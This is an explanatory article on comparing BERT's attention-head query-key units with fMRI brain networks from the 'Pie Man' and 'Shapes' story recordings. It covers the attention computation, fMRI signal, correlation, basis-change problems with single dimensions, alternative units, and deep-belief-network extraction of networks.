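# Matching the attention heads of language models to human brain networks measured with fMRI

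## What is compared, and why anyone would compare it

Matching attention heads to brain networks is a method for interpreting language models. Researchers give the same story to a language model and to people in a brain scanner. They track the activity of one attention head, a small part of the model, throughout the story and look for the brain network whose activity rises and falls most closely with it. If neuroscientists already know what that network does, the match may be a clue to what the head does.

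In the best-known case, *Coupling Artificial Neurons in BERT and Biological Neurons in the Human Brain* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with fMRI recordings of 75 people listening to a story. The story, "Pie Man" by Jim O'Grady, has 957 words and lasts about seven minutes. The listeners were volunteers at Princeton, and the scanner took an image of the whole brain every 1.5 seconds, or 282 images per listener. The researchers gave BERT the transcript and derived time series for 9,216 small units in the model and for 128 brain networks, with one value for each image. They then correlated every unit with every network. The network that correlates most strongly with a unit is that unit's anchor.

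BERT received the text of what the listeners heard, without the voice's pauses and emphasis. It also processes a long passage at once, so later words can affect how it treats earlier ones, while a listener has to wait for them. Liu and colleagues list this second difference as a limitation of their study.

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. BERT-base, the version used in most of these studies, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Much of the arithmetic in a layer is done on each token separately. Only the attention heads move information from one token to another. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 heads working in parallel, for a total of 144.

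The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind BERT and most later language models. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, whose values the model acquired in training. The results are three shorter vectors, of 64 numbers each in BERT-base: a query, a key and a value. To find out how much token B should contribute to token A, the head takes the dot product of A's query and B's key; that is, it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The full computation is

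softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and d is the length of a query or key. The softmax function converts each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then uses the weights to mix the value vectors, and the mixture is the head output for that token. The division by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the numbers in a query and a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would make training difficult.

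In the sentence "The reporter lost her notebook", a head might have scaled scores of 0, 3, 1, 1 and 0 between the query of "her" and the keys of the five words in order. (The numbers are invented.) Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.04, 0.73, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04. The head output for "her" is then mostly the value vector of "reporter", so later layers have a representation of "her" that includes information about whose notebook it was. Another head in the same layer, with different matrices, might give most of the weight to "notebook".

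The heads develop these roles during training, without anyone assigning them. Vaswani and colleagues already noted that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", many of them apparently related to syntax or meaning. Finding out which head does what is a problem in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

### What the scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen. When a patch of brain tissue becomes more active, the vessels supply more oxygen-rich blood than the tissue uses, which slightly strengthens the magnetic signal from that patch. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of fMRI, gives the typical change as 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of the baseline. The signal follows the input that neurons receive and process locally more closely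 than it follows their firing.

An fMRI image consists of small blocks called voxels, which measured 3 by 3 by 4 millimetres in the "Pie Man" recordings. The time between two successive images is the repetition time, or TR. At a TR of 1.5 seconds, a listener hears between three and four words of "Pie Man" per image.

The haemodynamic response, the rise and fall in blood oxygen after a burst of neural activity, peaks after 4 to 6 seconds and returns to baseline after about 12 to 20. In that time the speaker in "Pie Man" says another 27 to 45 words, so each image mixes the traces of several sentences. Researchers therefore blur and delay the model's time series with a standard response curve before they compare it with the brain. The curve is approximate because the response varies between people and brain regions. Koc and colleagues report that the timing in standard models can be off by up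 to 1 or 2 seconds, about the time between images.

Most fMRI research on language has used tightly controlled experiments: single words, isolated speech sounds, or pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. The studies here use naturalistic listening, in which people hear a story. *The "Narratives" fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents the collection that includes "Pie Man". The collection contains 891 scans of 345 people and 27 stories, with transcripts that give the start and end time of each word. These times make it possible to match the words to the brain images, and so to compare the scans with a model. The alignment software failed to locate 1.8 per cent of the words in the audio.

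A story engages every stage of comprehension in one session, as *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* points out in presenting a similar collection, with about six hours of stories for each of eight listeners. The drawback is that features of a story vary together in ways researchers don't control. For instance, longer written words tend to have more sounds. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, an essay for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, describes how models trained only on text could predict activity in auditory regions for this reason. When the researchers disrupted the model's information about word length, the prediction failed.

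### Functional brain networks

Activity in distant brain areas can rise and fall together. A set of such areas is a functional brain network. Here, a network consists of a spatial map, which shows how strongly each area belongs to it, and a single time series for the whole set.

Four networks come up repeatedly in this literature. The table's definition of the language network comes from *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*. Its definitions of the other three come from *Advanced Meditation Alters Resting-State Brain Network Connectivity Correlating With Improved Mindfulness*, where they are compact.

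| Network | Main areas | Usual description of its function |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Left frontal and temporal areas | Retrieving words and combining them into larger meanings |
| Default mode | Medial prefrontal cortex, posterior cingulate cortex, precuneus, angular gyrus | Reflective thought |
| Salience | Anterior cingulate cortex, anterior insula | Filtering and prioritizing incoming signals |
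| Working memory (roughly, the frontoparietal or central executive network) | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, posterior parietal cortex | Executive functions and cognitive control |

These descriptions are less precise than they look in a table. Uddin, Betzel and colleagues (2023), in *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature*, showed researchers pictures of brain networks and asked them to name each one. For one picture, 93 per cent of respondents wrote "default network", but only 22 per cent wrote "salience network" for another. Six of the 25 pictures with the least agreement were also labelled "default network". Only 77 of the 611 people who answered some of the survey finished it, so the percentages are rough. Still, two laboratories could plausibly find the same set of areas and name it differently.

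A network's function can also depend on what the person is doing. The multiple demand network, which overlaps with the working memory network in the table, becomes active in many kinds of difficult task. According to *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, when people merely listen, difficult words and sentence structures affect the language network but do not engage the multiple demand network. Listening to speech against noise does engage the multiple demand network. fMRI scanners are loud, so some of this network's responses may come from listening through noise rather than from the language of the story, even though the Princeton team usually checked that volunteers could hear comfortably.

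### The correlation

The usual measure of how closely a unit and a network move together is the Pearson correlation. If xₜ is the unit's value at image t, yₜ the network's value, and x̄ and ȳ their averages over the story, then

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² · Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

The correlation, r, lies between −1 and 1. It is high when the two series tend to be above their own averages at the same moments, and negative when one tends to be up while the other is down. Because the formula removes each series' average and scale, it can compare blood oxygen with the internal numbers of a language model, which have no common unit. The square of r is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84 per cent of the variation unexplained.

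Pearson's r compares the series image by image, so a unit whose series matched a network's perfectly but lagged it by three images could score close to zero. This is why the correction for the haemodynamic response matters.

### A known brain system as a label

Researchers who match attention heads to brain networks hope that the networks can serve as labels for unlabelled parts of a model. Much interpretability work starts from a behaviour and searches for the parts responsible for it. One well-known study traced how a small model, GPT-2 Small, identifies the indirect object of a sentence, and found a circuit of 26 heads. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, observe that this approach leaves few tools for describing the heads as a population before anyone has chosen a task. They correlate heads with one another, using statistics from brain-network research, and sort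 them into communities. They use no brain recordings and make no biological claim. The communities still need to be interpreted, and matching them to brain networks is one possible way to do that.

Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, gave the fullest early argument for using brain activity to interpret language models. Researchers can annotate parts of speech and so test whether a model's vectors contain that information, but they have no comparable annotation for high-level meaning. The brain does represent such meaning, so its activity can stand in for the missing annotation. Different processes also occur in different parts of the brain, whereas a model's vector may mix many kinds of information with no visible order. Toneva and Wehbe compared aligning the vectors with brain activity to using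 a "demultiplexer", a device that splits one mixed signal into separate channels.

The argument depends on how well researchers understand the brain areas involved, and Toneva and Wehbe acknowledged that there was no agreed theory of how the brain processes language. They also warned against reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in an area that a particular mental process is under way, even though the area may take part in several. They would interpret a match only if the area's function was well established in a similar task, or if the same experiment showed that the model and a specific process explained overlapping brain activity. The first condition would be hard to meet for a network whose name is still disputed.

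Neuroscientists often run nearly the same experiment for the opposite purpose, to explain the brain using the model. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), for example, gives language models the stories from the Princeton collection, including "Pie Man", and uses features of the models to predict the recordings. One objection, raised in the Transmitter essay, is that the models are poorly understood. Nobody designed their internal mechanisms to test a theory of the brain, so researchers must first discover what they compute. This gives neuroscientists a reason to want better interpretability tools. Interpretability researchers should also be careful, because a correlation between a model and the brain can explain one only if there is an independent explanation of the other.

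### From whole layers to small units

Before researchers matched single units to brain activity, Toneva and Wehbe compared whole layers. Earlier researchers had mostly used neural networks to study the brain. In 2018, for instance, Jain and Huth used a language model to estimate how much context different brain regions retain. A few had done the reverse, such as Søgaard, who proposed in 2016 that word vectors be judged by how well they predict eye movements and fMRI recordings. Toneva and Wehbe extended this second approach to the internal layers of four language models, including BERT. They used recordings of eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in the scanner, one word every half second. For each voxel, they fitted a regression that predicted its activity from all the numbers in a layer.

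The middle layers predicted brain activity best once the model had more than 15 words of context. Toneva and Wehbe then replaced the attention weights in one layer of BERT at a time with equal weights for every word. To their surprise, the early layers then predicted brain activity better for contexts of up to 25 words. They also tested the altered models on 13 kinds of grammatical sentence, and the models did significantly better than the original BERT on eight of them. This was encouraging because a finding about the brain had led to a testable change in a model. But the gains were mostly a few percentage points, and no single altered layer produced all eight.

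The idea of pairing individual parts of an artificial neural network with whole brain networks came from research on vision. In *Coupling Visual Semantics of Artificial Neural Networks and Human Brain Function*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022) gave image-recognition networks the frames of films that people had watched in a scanner. They recorded how strongly each filter, a small pattern detector, responded to each frame at its peak, and used Pearson correlation to pair the filters with 64 brain networks. Their stated aim was to annotate the filters with descriptions from brain imaging. The average correlation between paired filters and brain networks was above 0.2 for most of the image networks tested, and lower in a second set of recordings with only 15 viewers.

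Several of the same researchers then took part in the BERT study. Liu and colleagues argued that existing work on language used too coarse a unit, the layer, which combines the output of many heads that may be doing different things. They also objected that most studies treated each voxel or region as an independent unit, although brain functions depend on interactions between regions. They replaced the layer with a single query-key dimension of a single head, and the voxel with a functional brain network.

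The first objection is more persuasive, because a successful regression on a whole layer does not identify which head was responsible. The second fairly describes the usual analysis, but a researcher who has fitted a model to every voxel can still examine the resulting map network by network, and Toneva and Wehbe interpreted their voxels in groups of areas. The finer division also makes chance matches more likely, because 9,216 units and 128 networks give almost 1.2 million correlations for each story, and the method takes the largest one for each unit. It is also unclear whether one query-key dimension is the natural part of a model to label. A later study, *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (2024), linked groups of artificial neurons to brain networks instead.

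## Choosing the model unit and turning it into a time series

An attention head produces hundreds of numbers for each token, while a brain network has one value for each fMRI image. Before comparing them, a researcher has to choose which of the head's numbers to follow and reduce them to one value every 1.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues took the idea of following single query-key dimensions from visualisation software that displays them individually.

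### From queries and keys to one value per image

In BERT-base, the dot product that scores tokens i and j is a sum of 64 terms:

qᵢ · kⱼ = qᵢ₁kⱼ₁ + qᵢ₂kⱼ₂ + … + qᵢ₆₄kⱼ₆₄

Liu and colleagues left out the softmax that normally follows, so that the score splits exactly into these terms, one per dimension. Each dimension of each of the 144 heads is one unit, for a total of 9,216.

The time series of a unit takes five steps:

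1. Run the transcript through BERT and save every token's query and key in every head.
2. Assign each token to the image that the scanner was recording when the listeners heard it.
3. Take the m tokens of one image. In the chosen dimension, multiply the query number of each token by the key number of each token, itself included. This gives m² products.
4. Average the products. The average is the unit's value for that image.
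5. Repeat for every image, then convolve the series with a standard haemodynamic response curve. Liu and colleagues used the curve in SPM, a common software package for fMRI.

Convolution replaces each value with a weighted sum of earlier ones. Suppose the curve had weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at delays of two, three and four images. A unit with a value of 1 at image 10 and 0 everywhere else would have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 at images 12, 13 and 14. The real curve is longer and smoother. Convolution makes neighbouring values more similar, which makes chance correlations with the brain larger.

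### An average of products is a product of averages

Steps 3 and 4 have a shortcut. Every query number in the image meets every key number, so

(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢkⱼ = (1/m Σᵢ qᵢ) × (1/m Σⱼ kⱼ)

If two tokens have query numbers 1 and 3 and key numbers 2 and −1, the four query-key products are 2, −1, 6 and −3, and their average is 1. This equals the average query number, 2, times the average key number, 0.5.

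The shortcut saves computing time, but it also shows that a unit's series contains less information about attention than its definition suggests. Swapping the two tokens' key numbers leaves the value at 1, even though each token now matches the other's former key. The series therefore can't show which word in an image attends to which.

The unit's value can even be zero when attention is strong. If the query numbers for two tokens are 5 and −5 and the key numbers are the same, the products are 25, −25, −25 and 25, so this dimension strongly weights each token's attention toward itself and away from the other. But both averages are zero, so the unit's value is zero. The value is also ambiguous because it rises both when the two averages grow above zero and when they fall further below it.

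Liu and colleagues acknowledged that taking the mean may lose information and suggested trying the maximum or minimum. Neither would restore the pairing, because in a single dimension the largest product is always an extreme query number times an extreme key number, whichever tokens they belong to.

Leaving out the softmax causes a separate problem, because adding the same amount to all of a token's scores changes the scores but not its attention pattern, as Bento (2026) notes in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*. In the earlier example, the scores for "her" were 0, 3, 1, 1 and 0, and adding 10 to each would give the same weights.

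A constant added to every key has this effect, and BERT adds one, a bias it learned in training. This key bias does not affect attention, but it changes the series of every unit. If it raised the key numbers above from 2 and −1 to 12 and 9, the unit's value would go from 1 to 21 while the head's attention stayed the same. Part of a unit's series may therefore follow the average query, multiplied by a number that does not affect the head's behaviour. Subtracting the average key of the whole passage from each key before step 3 would remove this part. This takes almost no extra work, and anyone repeating the study should probably do it.

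### About four tokens at a time

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at once, so Liu and colleagues cut "Pie Man" into three segments of 505, 468 and 254 tokens, without breaking up sentences. The segments total 1,227 tokens, including punctuation marks, or 4.4 per image. The second story, "Shapes", has 1,095 tokens over 270 images, or 4.1 per image.

Each average thus covers only pairs of tokens that the listeners heard within the same second and a half. A pronoun that refers to a noun ten words back comes about three images after it. If a head specialises in linking such pairs, its time series omits the scores most relevant to that function.

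The series can still reflect earlier parts of the story. From the second layer up, the queries and keys come from token vectors that already include information that heads in lower layers brought in from elsewhere in the segment. A unit in layer 8 may therefore correlate with a brain network because of what the heads in layers 1 to 7 have done, so the correlation would not show that the head in layer 8 is responsible.

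In the first layer, unlike in later layers, a token's query and key depend only on which token it is and its position in the segment, because no head has yet moved information between tokens. A first-layer unit therefore summarizes which words the speaker used during each fMRI image and how far into the segment they came. If such a unit matches a brain network, the match can't be due to context, however sophisticated the network's usual function is.

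At the cut between segments at token 506 of "Pie Man", the model starts again with no record of the story so far, whereas the listeners heard the story without a break. The position numbers also restart, so the values of any position-sensitive unit will jump at both cuts. Within a segment, the vectors for the opening words can also contain information about words the listeners heard almost three minutes later.

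A sliding window avoids most of this. For each image, the researcher gives the model the words from that image and the preceding 30 seconds, and keeps only the vectors for the image's own words. The amount of context is then similar for every image after the first 30 seconds, and the context never includes words from later images. The model has to run 282 times instead of three, but this takes little compute for a model as small as BERT.

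Some tokens also need a rule for assigning them to an image. A word may begin in one image and end in the next. Punctuation marks have no timing, nor do the special tokens that BERT uses to mark the beginning and end of a segment. During a long pause, an image may have no tokens to average. Setting a unit's value to zero for such images is simple, but it builds the speaker's pauses into every unit's series. The brain responds to pauses too, so they can produce a correlation between the two.

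The short window also affects how to read the labels in the BERT study. Liu and colleagues labelled each unit by the parts of speech of the token pairs with the largest products, which they chose from all the pairs in a segment. Only about 1 per cent of the pairs in a segment fall within a single image, so a unit's label and its time series come from largely different pairs.

### Why a single dimension is partly arbitrary

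The 64 dimensions of a head also have no fixed identity. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives a short proof. Let X hold the token vectors and let W_Q and W_K be the matrices that produce the queries and keys. The scores are

QKᵀ = XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ

Now multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix M, and multiply W_K by the inverse transpose of M. In the product, M meets its own inverse and the two cancel:

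XW_QM(M⁻¹W_Kᵀ)Xᵀ = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ

The attention scores and all the model's later computations stay the same, but the individual query and key values change, so the units' time series change too. In BERT, keeping the scores the same also requires transforming the biases in the same way. This is called a change of basis because it describes the same vectors using different axes.

Rotation is the simplest case, because the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself. If a head has two dimensions and a token's query and key are both (1, 0), the products of their matching coordinates are 1 and 0. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the query and key are both (0.71, 0.71) and the products are 0.5 and 0.5. The score, which is the sum of the products, is 1 in both cases.

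The table extends this to three images, each with a single token whose query equals its key. The vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the last column gives the correlation with an imaginary brain network whose values are 1, 0 and 1.

| Series | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Correlation with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1, original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Dimension 2, original | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
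| Dimension 1, rotated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Dimension 2, rotated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sum of both, before and after | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the original version, dimension 1 matches the network perfectly. In the rotated version, neither dimension correlates with the network above 0.5, although the two versions give identical outputs for every text. The match therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, so it doesn't justify labelling dimension 1 with the network's function.

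Changes of basis cause problems when they mix dimensions. Reordering the dimensions is harmless because it only renumbers the units. Doubling a query number while halving the matching key number is also harmless because their product stays the same.

Training may limit the arbitrariness. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) observes that weight decay, a common technique which penalises large weights during training, pushes a model towards one of the equivalent versions. But the usual form penalises the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation does not change, so it doesn't favour either of the two versions in the table. Adam, the training algorithm for BERT, adjusts each weight separately and might favour some axes over others, so the dimensions may not be completely random.

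A researcher can use the existing recordings to test whether the original dimensions of the queries and keys have any special status. This involves applying a random rotation to the queries and keys of each head, recalculating the 9,216 series, and finding their strongest correlations with the brain networks. If the rotated units match the networks as well as the originals do, the original dimensions have no special status.

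One way to avoid this problem is to add up all 64 products, which gives the head's average score. No change of basis affects this score, but it leaves only one unit per head. Another way, which keeps several units, is to apply a singular value decomposition to W_QW_Kᵀ. This splits the matrix into at most 64 pairs of directions, ordered by strength, and each pair contributes separately to the score. The directions depend only on the product of the two matrices, so M does not affect them, but they are poorly defined where two strengths are nearly equal.

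*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) identifies the same mistake in two published comparisons between attention heads. One measured the angle between vectors from different heads, with each vector in its own head's coordinates, and used randomly drawn vectors as a benchmark. Both the angles and the benchmark change with the choice of basis.

### Rotary encoding and shared keys

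BERT adds information about a token's position to its vector before the first layer. Most newer models, including Meta's Llama family, instead use rotary position encoding, which groups the dimensions of a head into pairs. Just before the dot product, it rotates each pair of query numbers and each pair of key numbers by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair of dimensions. Because the query and key both rotate, position affects their dot product only through how far apart the two tokens are.

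This leaves much less freedom to change the basis, since the scores must stay the same at every distance between tokens. Bento shows that, within each pair of dimensions, one can only rotate the queries and keys together or scale them by inverse factors. Neither change affects the sum of the pair's two products. A pair of dimensions in one head is therefore a natural small unit in a rotary model, and BERT has no equivalent. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads with 128 dimensions each, or 65,536 such units.

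Rotary position encoding makes single dimensions a worse choice of unit. Suppose a token's query and key are both (1, 0) in some pair of dimensions. Where the encoding rotates the pair by 45 degrees, the products of the query and key in the two dimensions are 0.5 and 0.5. Where it rotates the pair by 90 degrees, they are 0 and 1. The time series of one dimension would therefore oscillate through the story even if the speaker kept repeating the same word. In the slowest-rotating pairs, the oscillation would look like a gradual drift, which easily correlates with the gradual drifts in fMRI recordings.

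Quantities that stay the same under a change of basis can be informative about what heads do. Bento uses a head's weights alone to calculate how much position can change its attention scores, relative to the part of the scores that depends only on content. In four rotary models, this quantity was low in induction heads, the heads that best continue a repeated sequence. Its rank correlation with how well heads continue such sequences ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. Because the quantity is a fixed number rather than a time series, it can't be matched with a brain network, but it could be used to independently check a label that a head was given from such a match.

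Many newer models also share keys and values between heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 sets of queries per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, each shared by four heads. The query-key units for those four heads therefore have different queries but the same keys. Li and colleagues found that the average correlation strength between the activity of heads in the same group was 0.36, compared with 0.18 for heads from different groups in the same layer. They measured activity as the amount each head writes to the model, which the next part explains. Four heads from one group that all match the language network are weaker evidence than four independent matches.

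### Other parts of the head

A researcher could use the attention weights instead of the queries and keys, since neither a change of basis nor a constant added to the keys affects the weights. In *Attention weights accurately predict language representations in the brain*, Lamarre, Chen and Deniz (2022) used them as features in a regression for each voxel. Earlier work had mostly used a model's word vectors. In a poster on the project, they explain that they wanted to study where the brain integrates context, and that the weights reflect this process in the model.

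Attention weights are awkward to turn into one time series per head. Each token's weights add up to 1, so their average over a passage of n tokens is always 1/n, whatever the head does. Researchers have to choose another summary, such as how evenly the weights are spread or the average distance between the tokens they connect. The weights also leave out the content that the head moves between tokens. A head can give 90 per cent of its weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero and so move almost nothing.

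*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared attention weights with head outputs as predictors of brain activity and found the weights only marginally relevant. This seems to conflict with the title of Lamarre and colleagues' paper. But Parra's recordings came from six people who read separate sentences averaging 13 words, which provide little context for attention, so the result doesn't rule out using the weights in studies of stories.

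The head output reflects both the attention weights and the values, but its 64 coordinates are as arbitrary as those of the queries. The head's output matrix turns these 64 numbers into a vector as long as the token's own. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that the coordinates are arbitrary because multiplying the value matrix by any invertible matrix and the output matrix by its inverse leaves this vector unchanged.

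So a single number from the head output has the same weakness as a query-key unit. Putting all 64 numbers into an ordinary regression avoids this, because the regression can undo any change of basis by adjusting its coefficients. Most studies that predict brain activity from whole heads use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Its predictions are the same after a rotation but can change if some dimensions are stretched more than others.

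Many researchers will want one series per head that they can correlate with a network directly. They could use the length of the head output, which is the square root of the sum of its 64 squared values. Rotating the output does not change its length, but stretching it does. Suppose a two-dimensional head output is (3, 4) in one image and (4, 3) in the next. Both have length 5. If the value matrix doubles the first dimension and the output matrix halves it again, the lengths become 7.2 and 8.5. The series now rises where it used to be flat, even though the model behaves as before.

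The solution is to measure one step later, after the output matrix. The vector at that point is what the head adds to the residual stream, the running total that each token carries from layer to layer. Li and colleagues use the length of this vector as the signal for each head, by analogy with the blood-oxygen signal in fMRI. They also subtract the part of each signal that can be predicted from the length of the residual stream, since all the heads in a layer read from the same stream and their signals tend to rise and fall with it. Without this correction, several heads might match a brain network only because of this shared variation.

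The length of a head's output vector measures how much the head writes, but not what it writes. A head that adds information about a character's location in one sentence and about the tense of a verb in the next could have the same length in both. When an fMRI image contains several tokens, it also matters whether we take the lengths before or after averaging. If the head writes (1, 0) for one token and (−1, 0) for another, the average of the two lengths is 1, but the length of the average vector is 0. Averaging the lengths is the better measure of how active the head was. Averaging the vectors first gives more weight to what the tokens have in common.

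### Feed-forward neurons

After the attention heads, each transformer layer has a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In BERT-base, it expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and reduces them to 768 again. The nonlinear function makes the 3,072 hidden neurons distinct units, unlike the dimensions of a head, because a later matrix generally couldn't separate two neurons that were mixed before the function. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis.

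Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, provide evidence that this matters in practice. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and looked for the smallest set of components that preserved its preference for "have" over "has" when everything else was fixed at its average value. Sets of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of feed-forward network outputs, which come after the reduction and have no privileged basis. They hypothesize that the difference in basis explains this result. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, but the difference is large.

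*Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, from the same group as the BERT study, uses feed-forward units, but takes the outputs rather than the hidden neurons. This gives 768 units in each of BERT's 12 layers, or 9,216 in total, and 131,072 units in Llama. The BERT total matches that of the earlier study because 12 heads with 64 dimensions also make 768, but the two sets of units are otherwise unrelated. The paper averages each unit's value over the tokens of an image, which avoids the products in the earlier definition. It matches groups of units with the brain, so its conclusions depend less on any single coordinate, although hidden neurons would still have been easier to defend.

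For labelling attention heads, a more basic drawback of either choice is that a match between a neuron and a brain network does not identify the head involved, because the feed-forward network operates on the combined output of all the heads in its layer and the layers below. Liu and colleagues raised the same objection to using whole layers.

The length of the vector a head writes is probably the best current choice for getting one time series per head. It stays the same under any change of basis within the head, takes the values into account, and doesn't require choosing a dimension to follow. A researcher who also needs to know what the head writes should keep the whole vector and use a regression. The table gives the number of units in BERT-base for each choice that determines that number.

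| Unit | Number in BERT-base | Does a change of basis within the head alter it? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query-key dimension, averaged over an image | 9,216 | Yes | Which word attends to which, distant pairs, the softmax, the values |
| Sum of all query-key dimensions in a head | 144 | No | The same |
| Pair of query-key dimensions (rotary models only) | None | No | The same |
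| Attention weights | Depends on the summary | No | What the head moves |
| One number of the head output | 9,216 | Yes | The rest of the output |
| Whole head output, in a regression | 144 sets of 64 | Not in ordinary regression; in ridge regression, stretching does | How the output matrix uses it |
| Length of the head output | 144 | Stretching does, rotation does not | What the head moves |
| Length of what the head writes | 144 | No | What the head writes |
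| Hidden feed-forward neuron | 36,864 | Not applicable; it has a privileged basis | Which head supplied the information |
| Feed-forward output | 9,216 | Not applicable, but it has no privileged basis | Which head supplied the information |

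## Extracting brain networks from the recordings

An fMRI image contains tens of thousands of voxels. Before matching brain networks to attention heads, a researcher has to group the voxels into networks and give each network one time series. The choice of method matters because a head can't be matched to a network that the method fails to separate from others.

### The two stories

The Narratives collection by Nastase and colleagues contains recordings that two Princeton laboratories made between 2011 and 2018. The stories last from 3 to 56 minutes and total about 4.6 hours. Anyone can download the audio, the raw images and several cleaned versions.

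Liu and colleagues used two stories from the dataset. Jim O'Grady told "Pie Man" to a live audience in New York in 2008. Its scans have 300 images, of which 282 cover the story, because the first 15 seconds are music and silence and the last 13 seconds are silent. "Shapes" describes an animation in which geometric figures act out the story of a boy who dreams about a monster. The 59 listeners heard two descriptions of the animation, one of the movements alone and one of the characters' intentions. Liu and colleagues used the description of intentions, which covers 270 images. Each listener also watched the animation, but the order varied, so some already knew the story when they heard it.

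Nastase and colleagues recommend leaving out seven of the 82 "Pie Man" listeners because activity in their auditory cortex did not rise and fall with the other listeners'. That leaves 75, the number Liu and colleagues used in the BERT study. However, Liu and colleagues describe their 75 as a random selection, which would on average include about six of the seven. They also give the same voxel size for both stories, 3 by 3 by 4 millimetres, whereas the collection's documentation gives 2 by 2 by 2 for "Shapes". Anyone repeating the study therefore has to resample at least one of the recordings to a common grid before pooling them.

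The BERT study used a version of the data that Nastase and colleagues had already cleaned. They had blurred the images to a smoothness of 6 millimetres, which helps when the same area sits in slightly different places in different brains. They had also used regression to remove signals related to head movement, signals from white matter and the fluid around the brain, and fluctuations with periods longer than 128 seconds. Removing these slow fluctuations eliminates scanner drift, but also any brain response that builds up over several minutes of a story. Liu and colleagues then rescaled each voxel's time series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

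### The deep belief network

To find the networks, Liu and colleagues used a volumetric sparse deep belief network. Dong (2019), in *Functional Brain Network Analysis Based on Unsupervised Deep Learning*, describes the method in detail. Its building block is the restricted Boltzmann machine, a model with a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, which learn patterns in the data. Every visible unit has a weighted connection to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer have no connections with one another. The response of hidden unit j is an S-shaped function of

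Σᵢ vᵢWᵢⱼ + bⱼ

where vᵢ is the value of voxel i, Wᵢⱼ the weight between the voxel and the hidden unit, and bⱼ a constant.

During training, the model looks at an image, computes the hidden responses, and reconstructs the image from them. It then changes each weight in proportion to

⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction − β · sign(Wᵢⱼ)

The first two terms measure how often a voxel and a hidden unit are active together, the first in the real images and the second in the reconstructions. Their difference strengthens the connection when the two are active together more often in the real images. The last term, the L1 penalty, pulls every weight towards zero by the same small amount at each step, so only weights that the data consistently support stay large. This makes the network "sparse" and produces maps with a limited number of bright areas instead of a faint pattern over the whole brain.

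The extraction in the BERT study then goes as follows:

1. Pool the images of all listeners from both stories. This gives 37,080 images, each of which is one training example.
2. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine with 512 hidden units on the images.
3. Train another with 256 hidden units on the responses of those 512, and a last one with 128 hidden units on the responses of the 256.
4. Multiply the three weight matrices. With N voxels, their sizes are N × 512, 512 × 256 and 256 × 128, so the product is N × 128. Each of its columns is the spatial map of one network.
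5. Feed each listener's images through the trained model in order, and record the response of each of the 128 final hidden units. These are the networks' time series for that listener.
6. Average each network's series over the listeners of a story.

The multiplication in step 4 adds up the contributions of all the paths from a voxel to a final hidden unit. Suppose a voxel has weights of 0.5 and 0.2 to two hidden units, and those units have weights of 0.8 and −1 to a unit in the next layer. The voxel's value in that unit's map is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.2.

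This calculation ignores the S-shaped function between the layers, but the time series in step 5 includes it. An area can therefore look important in a map even though its activity barely changes the network's time series, because it feeds hidden units that are operating where the curve is nearly flat. Correlating each network's time series with the original voxels is an easy way to check whether the map and the series agree.

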